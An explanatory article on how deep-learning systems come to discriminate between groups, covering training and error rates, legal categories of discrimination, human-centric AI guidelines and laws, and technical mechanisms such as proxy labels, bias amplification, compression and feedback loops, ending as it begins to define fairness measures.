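# Discrimination by deep-learning systems and the remedies of human-centric AI

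## What deep learning, discrimination and human-centric AI mean

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples instead of written rules. A developer collects many examples of a task and adjusts a neural network, a large mathematical function arranged in layers, until its outputs match the examples well. Companies and public authorities use deep-learning systems to recognise faces, transcribe speech, read medical images, rank job applicants and write text. Because the examples come from unequal societies, the systems can reproduce that inequality, for example by making more mistakes about one group than another or by passing over members of one group for jobs. Discrimination is wrongful disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids unequal treatment. Human-centric AI is the principle that AI should serve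 people, respect their dignity and rights, including freedom from discrimination, and remain under their control. Since 2019, governments and international bodies have put versions of this principle into guidelines, and the European Union has put it into a statute.

### From examples to a decision

In a hypothetical case, an employer wants software to rank job applications, and the developer uses a deep network. The employer has kept 100,000 old applications and knows whether a recruiter invited each applicant to an interview. Each application is an example, and its label is the recruiter's decision, stored as 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection.

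The developer turns every application into a list of numbers that stand for its words, dates and grades, and feeds the list into the network's first layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the numbers by its own weights, adds the products, changes the sum in a simple way (often by turning negative sums into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. These scores are useless at first because the weights start out random.

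Training changes the weights. The developer first picks a loss, which is a formula for how wrong a score is. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the right answer. If a recruiter invited an applicant and the network's score was 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if the score was 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The training program averages the loss over the examples and works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

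new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the average loss

In practice the program does this many thousands of times, each time on a small random batch of applications. A large language model is a deep network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Its training begins with the same loop, with the next piece of the text as the label.

The procedure doesn't refer to groups of people. The average gives every application equal weight, so if nine in ten come from group A, the average loss is 0.9 times the average loss in group A plus 0.1 times the average loss in group B. A change can therefore lower the overall average even if it raises the loss per person in group B by almost nine times as much as it lowers it in group A.

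The network outputs a score, which the employer turns into a decision by setting a threshold, say 0.7, and interviewing everyone above it. (If the employer interviews the top fifty instead, the threshold depends on how the other applicants score.) People made the other choices too, and the most consequential is the label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, contrasts hiring with spam filtering. People roughly agree on which messages are spam, but they may disagree on whether a good employee is the one who sells most or the one who is never late. If poorer staff live further from work and so arrive late more often, using punctuality as the label counts against them even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else. The employer in the example chose an even stranger label, past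 recruiters' decisions, so its network imitates those recruiters whether or not they chose well.

Plenty of software sold as AI is not deep learning. Logistic regression, for instance, gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. Like deep learning, it fits its weights to examples, and its scores can disadvantage a group in the same ways, so writers on discrimination often treat all these methods together. Zuiderveen Borgesius does so openly, for readability. But an analyst can read a regression's weights directly, which is impossible with the millions or billions of weights in a large network. Lepri, Oliver and Pentland (2021), in *Ethical Machines*, describe deep models as opaque by nature. They note that the main workaround is to approximate the network with a simpler model that people can follow, and that the approximation is usually imperfect.

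### Two kinds of error

A threshold produces two kinds of mistake. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses, here the share of suitable applicants who score too low. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, here the share of unsuitable applicants who get an interview. In an invented example, 1,200 people apply and the employer knows which of them are suitable.

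| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, above the threshold | 320 | 48 |
| Suitable, below the threshold | 80 | 32 |
| Unsuitable, above the threshold | 60 | 6 |
| Unsuitable, below the threshold | 540 | 114 |
| False negative rate | 80 of 400 = 20% | 32 of 80 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 60 of 600 = 10% | 6 of 120 = 5% |

The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the property in question, is 40% in both groups. The network classifies 85% of all applicants correctly, but it misses suitable people in group B twice as often as in group A. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) treats it as the field's basic insight that a system can be very accurate on average and still systematically disadvantage part of the population.

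Lowering the threshold for everyone would admit some of the 112 suitable people who fell below the old one, but also more unsuitable people. Which error is more harmful depends on how the system is used. In hiring, a false negative harms the suitable applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. When police use a face matcher to search for a suspect, a false positive can get an innocent person jailed.

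Group B's 40% rate is based on only 80 people, so chance alone could easily shift it by ten percentage points in either direction. If an analyst looks only at women over fifty in group B, perhaps ten suitable applicants remain, which is too few for the rate to mean much. Ferrara argues that standard measures often flag gaps in small groups that are just noise, while rigid cut-offs miss real gaps in large groups. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group.

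The other difficulty is that the example depends on knowing how well every applicant would work. An employer finds out how well its recruits work, but not how the people it rejected would have worked, so the false negative rate in hiring usually stays unknown. A researcher who tests a face matcher on photographs of known people can measure that rate.

### When a disparity is discrimination

Ranking applicants means treating them differently, and nobody objects to that as such. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls neutral sorting "differentiation" and keeps "discrimination" for the objectionable or illegal kind. A third term, "disparity", means a measured difference between groups in errors or outcomes, whatever its cause and whether or not it is wrong. The table above contains a disparity, but the counts alone cannot establish discrimination.

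It can be hard to say when a disparity in error rates amounts to discrimination. Imagine a deep network that compares a live picture of a face with a stored one, and fails to recognise one in a hundred members of one group and four in a hundred of another. If the network unlocks a phone, the people it fails to recognise can type in a code. If a benefits office uses it as the only way to prove identity, they go without money until an official steps in. The network and the disparity are the same in both places, but the case for calling it discrimination is far stronger at the benefits office, because people there lose something they are entitled to and have no way round the failure. The case is stronger still if the office knew about the disparity and could have bought a better system. Some would call the phone discriminatory too, because a company that knowingly sells a product that works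 worse for one group shows its members less respect. That position is reasonable, but it depends on a view about respect that measuring error rates can't confirm or refute.

Most anti-discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that software can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any of these characteristics, and that such sorting can be unfair without being illegal, for instance by deepening social inequality. An example might be a network that gave lower scores to everyone who applied late at night.

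### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lepri and colleagues summarise legal discrimination as applying different rules to similar situations or the same rule to different situations. The first corresponds roughly to direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic and is called "disparate treatment" in the United States. The second corresponds to indirect discrimination, or "disparate impact" in the United States, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The classification matters in EU law because an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For direct discrimination, the law allows only narrow exceptions for most characteristics.

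Suppose the network gives higher scores to applicants with unbroken careers. This preference applies to everyone, but it disadvantages women more because more women than men interrupt work to raise children or look after relatives, so it looks like a clear case of indirect discrimination. Now suppose also that the recruiters who supplied the labels used to reject mothers returning from maternity leave, and that the network learned to penalise precisely the kind of gap that maternity leave creates in a CV. EU law counts worse treatment because of pregnancy or maternity leave as direct sex discrimination. Nobody at the employer today needs to intend to harm women in either case, and the applicants' scores could be identical in both, so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which kind of discrimination occurred.

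Deleting the applicant's sex from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because the career gap remains as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. Lepri and colleagues call this deletion "blindness" and give the example of a lender that ignores race but uses the postal code, which largely reveals race in a segregated city. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Michal Kosinski and colleagues on more than 58,000 volunteers, in which a model using Facebook "Likes" distinguished African Americans from white Americans in 95% of cases. That model was a simple regression, and a deep network has at least as good a chance of finding such information in the data.

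Equal outcomes do not prove equal treatment either. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out. For example, the employer's network might give women more credit than men for high grades but deduct more for a career gap. It could then select men and women at the same rate, yet score a woman with average grades and a career gap lower than a man with the same record.

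### Losing a job and being caricatured

The harm in the examples so far has been the loss of an interview, a benefit or, in the police example, a person's liberty. Researchers call this allocative harm. They use the term representational harm when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves it out. An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman and every judge as a white man does not deny anyone a job. Any harm it does comes from shaping what millions of viewers expect of nurses and judges.

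The two kinds of harm need different evidence. A researcher can count missed applicants against some standard of suitability, but there is no correct picture of "a judge" to compare with. Whether a set of images counts as skewed depends on whether it should match the judges a country has or those it would have if careers were open to all. The law also applies more easily to allocation, since statutes against discrimination mostly concern areas such as employment, housing and services, where a claimant can point to a particular loss. Sometimes one output does both kinds of harm. A large language model that drafts references and describes men as brilliant and women as helpful repeats a stereotype, and may keep a particular woman from getting the post.

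### The founding texts of human-centric AI

Human-centric AI became an official term over a few months in 2019. That year Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, a government advisory body, set out seven principles. The first is that the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards, and that people must decide for themselves how to use it. Under the sixth, designers of AI should ensure that all people are treated fairly, "without unjustified discrimination" on grounds such as race, gender, nationality, age, political beliefs and religion. The list is open-ended but does not mention disability. The council also wanted ordinary citizens to know that data can mislead through social conditions and the malice of users as well as through statistical bias, the only purely technical problem of the three.

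In April 2019 an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. One of the guidelines' seven requirements for AI systems is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Under this requirement, developers must avoid unfair bias, because it can marginalise vulnerable groups and worsen prejudice, and systems should be accessible to everyone regardless of disability. In July 2020 the group published a checklist that developers and users of AI can complete themselves.

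The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its own principles in May 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD asks "AI actors", meaning those who build, deploy or operate systems, to respect human rights throughout a system's life. Principle 1.2 was originally headed "Human-centred values and fairness", and it placed "non-discrimination and equality" in the middle of a list of values, after freedom, dignity and privacy. When the member states revised the text in 2024, they removed "human-centred" from the heading but kept it in the body, and they moved non-discrimination and equality to the front of the list. The revised text also includes harmful bias among the risks that AI actors should manage at every phase of a system's life.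 An OECD recommendation is not legally binding but expresses a political commitment.

UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific organisation, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. The recommendation has the backing of the widest membership. According to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, all 193 member states adopted it, human rights and dignity are its cornerstone, and it stresses human oversight. Its principles include "Fairness and non-discrimination", and its values include diversity and inclusiveness.

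Article 1 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 brought the term human-centric AI into binding law. Under that article, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and encourage the adoption of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act must also give strong protection to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The article does not mention discrimination, but it refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids discrimination in its Article 21.

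Lepri and colleagues state the purpose of human-centric AI more explicitly than most academic writers. They define it as a social and technological framework that strengthens individuals' abilities and serves human development, and they require privacy with control over one's own data, transparency with accountability, and fairness. They do not want trustworthy AI as a means of getting more people to adopt AI. Official texts do include adoption or commercial advantage among their aims. The OECD's preamble refers to turning trustworthiness into a competitive advantage, and the AI Act's opening sentence includes promoting the "uptake" of AI. The difference matters when testing reveals that a system serves one group badly and nobody knows how to repair it. Dropping the system would not defeat any aim of the framework Lepri and colleagues describe, but a government that also wants uptake has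 a reason to keep it running.

### Five demands

These papers differ in tone but call for much the same things, five of which are concrete enough to try out.

One remedy is testing by group. Neither Japan's council nor the OECD explicitly calls for comparing error rates, but managing the risk of harmful bias, as the OECD asks, requires counting results separately for each group. The EU's expert group comes closer with its call for "auditability", meaning that others can examine the algorithms, the data and the design process. Technical correction follows from testing. Lepri and colleagues survey methods that change the training or adjust the finished predictor, and the OECD wants people to be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

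Human oversight appears in nearly every text. The employer might have a recruiter read each application before rejecting it, or only have a manager who watches the overall results and can switch the ranking off. The expert group accepts several such arrangements. Zuiderveen Borgesius doubts that a person at the end of the process changes much, because people who lack time or context may approve whatever the computer recommends.

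Of these demands, transparency with redress matters most to a rejected applicant, who sees one refusal and cannot compare it with others. The OECD asks for information that lets people harmed by a system challenge its output, and the expert group asks for accessible redress. The last demand is that those affected participate. The expert group wants stakeholders involved throughout a system's life, Japan's council wants governments to listen to people who struggle to make themselves heard, and Lepri and colleagues want citizens to help develop and evaluate systems in the real world. None of them explains what should happen when the people consulted reject a system.

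### Are the principles too vague?

Critics say such principles are too vague to decide a case, and on the wording alone they are right. Japan's council rules out "unjustified" discrimination, but its text gives no way to tell whether a preference for unbroken careers is unjustified. The OECD qualifies its demands with phrases such as "appropriate to the context", and an employer can argue that almost anything is appropriate to its context. "Fairness" is just as vague, since people with opposing political philosophies could all endorse it. Lepri and colleagues concede that there are several mathematical measures of fairness, that a system cannot in general satisfy them all at once, and that choosing one means taking a side in political philosophy. They contrast John Rawls, who held that equally talented and willing people should have equal prospects wherever they start in society, with the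 libertarian Robert Nozick, on whose view removing society's biases may do new harm to other people.

Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, criticises the idea of human-centred AI itself. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, Ryan questions, among other things, the assumptions that humans are not already at the centre of AI and that "the human" can guide its development. Discrimination in hiring raises a more practical version of this worry. The employer, the recruiter, and the successful and rejected applicants are all human, so putting humans at the centre does not determine whose interests come first.

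Legislators have since turned the principles into law to some extent, as their defenders point out. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations, among others, use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their laws or guidance, and the AI Act backs its statement of purpose with legal duties. But a shared definition determines only which software a rule covers, and the statement of purpose, in Article 1, is hardly more precise than the earlier guidelines. In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius argued against a single set of rules for all AI, because different values are at stake in different sectors, and urged governments to enforce existing law.

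That older law answers the charge of vagueness better, at least for discrimination. It does not define fairness either, but it establishes who has to justify what. Once a rejected woman has shown that the ranking disadvantages women, the employer has to explain what legitimate aim the preference for unbroken careers serves and why no less harmful criterion would have served it. This is difficult if the employer's only evidence is that past recruiters liked unbroken careers.

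## How training turns social inequality into model behaviour

In the hiring example, the network learned to prefer unbroken careers because past recruiters preferred them. This is one of seven mechanisms by which ordinary training can turn social inequality into a disparity in a system's outputs, even without ill will from anyone. Several can operate in one system at once, and they need different repairs, so choosing a repair requires knowing which mechanisms are present.

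### Too few examples

Because a small group contributes little to the average loss, training at first adjusts the network almost entirely to fit everyone else. A deep network has enough parameters to fit the small group later, but with so few examples it may fit the traits of individuals instead of what they share, in which case it makes more mistakes about new members of the group.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a standard deep image network to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. (The data set records only whether someone is male, so "women" here means everyone else.) The network classified 94.7% of new photographs correctly, but it missed 63% of the blond men, compared with 19% of the blond women. An analyst who looked only at total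 errors would have concluded that the network worked better for men, since it was wrong about 2.4% of them and 7.2% of the women. The data set includes many men, but so few of them are blond that guessing "not blond" for a man is nearly always correct. The same could happen in medicine with a disease that the records rarely show in women.

A model sometimes performs well on a group even when the training data contains few examples of it. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small deep network to read handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, about a twelfth of the number for each other digit. The network still read 97% of new 8s correctly, compared with 99% of 2s. Group size mattered much more when only 50 examples remained. In the paper's experiment with wildlife photographs, the network recognised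 reptiles well although they were fairly rare in the training data. How many examples a group needs depends on how varied its members are and how easily the network can confuse them with others, so counting each group's examples is a poor way to predict which groups will be harmed.

### Labels that stand in for need or merit

Hospitals want to know who needs care and employers want to know who will be good staff, but their records do not measure need or merit directly. Developers therefore have to choose a stand-in as the label. If the records understate one group's need or merit, the model learns to understate it too.

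Suppose patients in group B receive 80% as much care as equally ill patients in group A, and a developer trains a model using spending as the label for illness. Even if the model predicted spending perfectly, a patient in group B would have to be 25% more ill than a patient in group A to get the same score (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the model's predictions of spending already contain no errors.

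*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that a commercial risk-prediction tool used in American hospitals gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were less ill. The tool worked on insurance claims and was not a deep-learning system. Hospitals used its scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care, and those above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital with their medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The tool predicted spending, and at a given score the two groups did cost about the same. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care.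 Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Some of the same researchers later advised dozens of health organisations. Their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) reports, from that consulting work and not from a survey, that labels that measured the wrong thing were far more common than unrepresentative training data. It also explains that such labels escape notice because a routine test compares predictions with the label. The hospital tool would have passed that test for both groups. To find the fault, someone has to state what the software should predict. The playbook extends the point to lenders, who have data on income but not on creditworthiness, and to courts, which have data on arrests but not on crimes committed.

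Later work has partly automated the search for less biased labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a statistical tool needed only 1,024 patients' records to identify the least biased of three labels that people had proposed: chronic illnesses, avoidable costs and total costs.

### Race in an X-ray

When the training labels are lower for one group, any feature that distinguishes that group helps to predict the labels. Training then strengthens the weights that detect such features, even if the data contain no column for race or sex. A person can recognise a postal code or a career gap as a possible proxy, but may be unable to see the proxy in an image.

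*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether standard deep networks could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Radiologists had assumed for decades that neither they nor software could. Using about 680,000 chest X-rays of some 209,000 patients from three American collections, the researchers trained the networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or white) from the image alone. They then tested each network on new patients from its own collection and from the others, and repeated the experiment with other kinds of scan.

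They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. For Black patients, for example, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect network.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same collection | 0.97–0.99 |
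| Chest X-ray, different collection | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

The last three rows and a series of experiments with damaged images rule out the obvious reasons as full explanations for the networks' ability to predict race. The researchers filtered out everything except fine texture until the radiologists among them could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the networks still predicted race well. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked nearly as well as all of it. However, after training on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, so patterns of disease may contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest.

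These networks were trained to predict race, unlike diagnostic products. *Reading Race*, the study's preprint (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes a more relevant test. The researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze all its layers except the last, and fitted a new last layer to predict race from what the frozen layers computed. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86, so the disease detector had kept a good deal of information about race without being trained to do so.

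A model can retain information about race without using it to make a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different races, but none of their experiments shows a diagnosis changing because a model detected race. They found no new disparities themselves and base the inference on other studies of error gaps in medical imaging. They do establish that deleting the race column, or trying to blur race out of the image, is very unlikely to stop a chest X-ray system from detecting race.

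The result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes deep networks that predicted age and sex reliably from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race poorly, especially at other institutions. Their limited success with race seemed to come from characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples of patients. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that machine-learning models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity without images, from vital signs alone.

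### What words keep company with

A program can learn a stereotype from text that no recruiter or hospital has labelled. When it learns which words tend to occur near each other, it also learns that "nurse" tends to occur near "she".

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), published in *Science* in 2017, measured human-like biases in word embeddings. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, here 300, so that words that appear near similar words get similar lists. The embeddings came from GloVe, a statistical method without the many layers of a deep network, which its makers had already fitted to 840 billion words and word fragments from the web.

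Their embedding association test imitates a test from psychology, in which people sort words by pressing keys and are often quicker when, say, male names share a key with career words. The computer version measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each first name in the test:

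association = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

The researchers average this over eight male names such as John and Paul, subtract the average over eight female names such as Amy and Joan, and divide by the standard deviation over all sixteen:

effect size = (average for male names − average for female names) ÷ standard deviation

For careers and family, the embedding's effect size was 1.81 out of a maximum of 2. When the researchers reshuffled the words at random, a difference as large turned up less than once in a thousand times. Female words were also closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). The psychological test had produced an effect size of only 0.72 for careers and family, but this doesn't mean the embedding is more sexist than the people tested, because its effect size describes variation among words, while the test's describes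 variation among people.

The embeddings also reflected facts about employment. How strongly they associated 50 occupations with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. This complicates the word "bias", since an accurate picture of who does which job today can still harm a woman who applies for one that few women do. The embeddings also placed typical European-American names closer to pleasant words than African-American names. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words, which would rate a review higher if it mentioned an actor with a European-American name.

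*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes the prejudice people state openly with the prejudice they reveal unknowingly, and so measures neither properly. This is a serious problem for a psychologist but matters less here, because a model trained on the text learns both. Large language models have since replaced fixed embeddings for most purposes. They compute a new list of numbers for a word in each context, so a test of isolated words cannot show how such a model will treat a job application.

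### How 70% becomes 100%

A model can also exaggerate the inequality in its data, whereas the mechanisms described so far at worst reproduce it. For example, if 70 of 100 photographs of people in kitchens show women, but all are too blurred to reveal the person's sex, a network trained with the usual loss would learn to give each photograph a score of 0.7 for "woman". That score is the correct probability. But if the system has to name one sex for each photograph, it makes the fewest errors by answering "woman" every time. It then gets 30 photographs wrong and labels 100% of the people as women, when the true share is 70%.

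The developer could preserve the proportions by having the system label a random 70% of the photographs "woman". It would then mislabel about 21 women and 21 men, for a total of 42 errors. So the exaggeration comes from choosing the most likely answer, and avoiding it this way adds 12 errors. The system could avoid choosing between "woman" and "man" by reporting the score or leaving the person's sex out of the caption.

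Real photographs contain clues, so real amplification is milder. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it on a collection of photographs in which people had labelled the activity and who was performing it. For each activity they calculated the share of men:

bias score = images with a man ÷ (images with a man + images with a woman)

They then compared the score in the training data with the score in the system's own labels for new photographs. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs used for training and in 16% of the system's labels. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. Across 212 activities, the imbalance grew by 5.0 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points where one sex already made up more than 70%. In a second collection, which covered everyday objects, the average was 3.6 points. The results varied widely, and fewer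 than half of the activities showed any amplification. In this hybrid system, a deep network extracted features from the image, and a simpler statistical model used them to choose the activity and the person together. That second step lets "cooking" count as evidence for "woman", even when the face is clearly visible.

### Making a network smaller or more private

Developers often change a network for reasons unrelated to social groups. For example, they compress it to run on a phone, either by pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, or by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Weights that help only with rare cases contribute little to average accuracy, so a developer who checks only the average may not notice their removal.

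Hooker and colleagues pruned 95% of the weights in their hair-colour network, and its accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the false positive rate, here the share of people without blond hair whom the network called blond, rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. The researchers conclude that compression amplifies existing bias against under-represented groups. Their figures support this more clearly for age than for sex. The men's false positive rate rose from only 0.9% to about 1.4%, while the share of blond women whom the network missed rose from 19% to about 27%, a larger increase than for blond men in both relative and absolute terms. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes, but by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

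Later studies also found uneven effects, but not always in the same direction. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which pruning increased bias and further training only partly reversed this, and another in which networks quantised with synthetic data showed less bias than those quantised with real data. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compressing large language models barely changed an overall score for stereotyping but shifted the scores for individual groups. One method of quantising Llama 2, an open model from Meta, raised the bias score for age by 9.4 and lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. These results suggest that compression changes which groups are affected by errors, and that nobody can predict which groups those will be.

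Privacy protection has a more predictable drawback. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's record. To provide it in deep learning, the training program usually computes each example's gradient, which is the direction and size of the weight change based on that example. The program shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length ("clipping"), then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before it changes the weights.

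Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use their handwritten digits to show why this hurts a small group. At the start of ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the rare 8s and less than 3 for common digits, because the network had most to learn about the 8s. Clipping to a length of 1 removes eleven-twelfths of a gradient of 12 and two-thirds of a gradient of 3. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the noise could easily outweigh what remained of their influence. With both clipping and noise, accuracy fell from 97% to 77% on the 8s and from 99% to 98% on the 2s. With either step alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%.

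The pattern also appeared in more realistic tasks, such as training a network to classify the sex of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. One exception was in a system that predicts the next word someone will type. Differential privacy made it better for people with extremely small vocabularies, because it pushed the network towards the most common words. The people disadvantaged by differential privacy are those with rare or complicated data, who usually but not always belong to minorities. Larger batches narrow the gap but weaken privacy, and *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) examines ways to prevent it. This is a problem for human-centric AI, whose principles demand both privacy and non-discrimination, because a developer who improves one may weaken the other.

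### When outputs become training data

Suppose the employer retrains its network every year on the previous year's decisions, most of which the old network made. The new network then learns from labels that reflect the old network's biases. Similarly, developers who collect text and image tags from the web also collect the output of earlier models.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse a simple version. In every round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and the developer retrains on everything so far. Suppose a newly trained model always exaggerates the bias in its training data by the same amount, δ, and let b be the excess bias that has built up in those data. People's labels add no excess, while the model's labels carry b + δ. The data stop changing when the mixture of new examples has the same excess as the old ones:

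b = k ÷ (m + k) × (b + δ), which gives b = (k ÷ m) × δ

The model adds its own δ, so its total excess settles at (m + k) ÷ m × δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that this is the upper limit in the general case, assuming the exaggeration does not grow with the data set. If models label four in five new examples and δ is 2 percentage points, the excess stays below 10 points however long the loop runs.

A limit of that kind is reassuring only when δ is small. The researchers ran the loop on the activity photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used, again with a system that combined a deep network and a simpler statistical model. They picked activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. The average in the data was 70%, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models labelled four-fifths of the new photographs and 95% when they labelled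 half. In activities dominated by men, the share of men also rose. In another test, a deep network classified pictures of animals and vehicles, and half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" labels had risen by less than one percentage point. The network's accuracy improved over those rounds because it had more data, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

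These loops leave out much of what happens outside a laboratory. The photographs that people take never change in response to the model, and the people who label them are never influenced by it, although studies of people working with AI suggest that they can be. Ferrara describes a different loop, which doesn't require a model to train on its own labels. It occurs in networks of people or organisations where software recommends connections. Those connections make some groups more visible, which leads to further recommendations, while groups at the edge of the network become more isolated.

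### What deep networks add

Most of these problems also occur in simpler models. The hospital tool learned from a biased label and GloVe learned biased associations from text, though neither is a neural network. A logistic regression also minimises an average loss, will label all 100 kitchen photographs "woman" if its threshold is 0.5, and can be trained on its own outputs. It is even less able than a deep network to fit a small group, because it applies a single set of weights to everyone.

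Deep networks differ from simpler models mostly in how they acquire proxies. In a regression, each proxy enters through a column that somebody chose to include, whereas a deep network builds its own features from pixels or sound. The X-ray experiments suggest that these features can include proxies for race that experts cannot see even when they know what to look for. Pruning is also largely a concern for deep learning, since few developers would remove most of the weights from a small model. The clipping and noise of differential privacy can affect any model that learns from gradients, though Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated the uneven loss of accuracy across groups in deep networks.

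Surprisingly, networks that fit their training data almost perfectly sometimes reproduce the proportions in the data instead of choosing the most common answer whenever they are unsure. Taori and Hashimoto suggest this is why the share of dogs stayed so stable. They also overtrained a small language model that had fallen into repetitive output. It became far less repetitive over the rounds of feedback, but much worse at predicting new text. The proportions did not hold in the activity photographs, where stability would have mattered for women and men.

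### Is bias only a data problem?

Engineers often say that a biased model merely reflects biased data. The best argument for this view starts with the training procedure, which contains no rule about race or sex, so whatever a model associates with a group comes from its training examples. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan says that models trained on human language "will inevitably imbibe these biases", because the same patterns that carry prejudice also carry meaning. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives a method for tracing such associations to their sources. The other mechanisms also seem to need unequal data. If half of the people in the kitchen photographs were men, there would be no majority to guess, and if the 8s were as common as other digits, clipping would reduce accuracy on them much less.

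Developers' choices can change how a model treats different groups even when the data stay the same. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models with and without differential privacy, using the same 500 images of the digit 8, and accuracy on that digit differed by 20 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues kept their training data but adjusted how the system chose its labels, which reduced average bias amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the hospital case, the records contained both costs and illnesses, and the tool's developer chose costs as the label. Even if the choice of label counts as part of the data, it is still the developer's decision, so blaming the data does not excuse the developer.

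The reply is stronger against the claim that bias is *only* a data problem. Most of these mechanisms may need unequal data, but how unequal a model's outputs are depends heavily on choices made after the data are collected. Fixing the data is also a less technical task than it sounds. The occupations in the embedding study were skewed because the jobs themselves were, so making the text more accurate would not remove the skew. Someone would have to decide which associations a model should learn, and for what use.

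Testing a system for discrimination requires measuring the finished system's results for each group against what its users need to know. A balanced training set is not enough evidence that the system treats groups fairly, and neither is a test run before the developer compressed the network, added privacy protections or set its threshold.

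## Measures of fairness and why they conflict

After a developer has counted a system's results for each group, someone has to decide which figures should be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed several measures of fairness, each with its own formula and moral idea. When the groups' base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot satisfy all of these measures.

The formulas in this section use the hiring example. P(selected | A) is the share of group A's applicants whom the system selects, and P(selected | suitable, A) is the share of group A's suitable applicants whom it selects.

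### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

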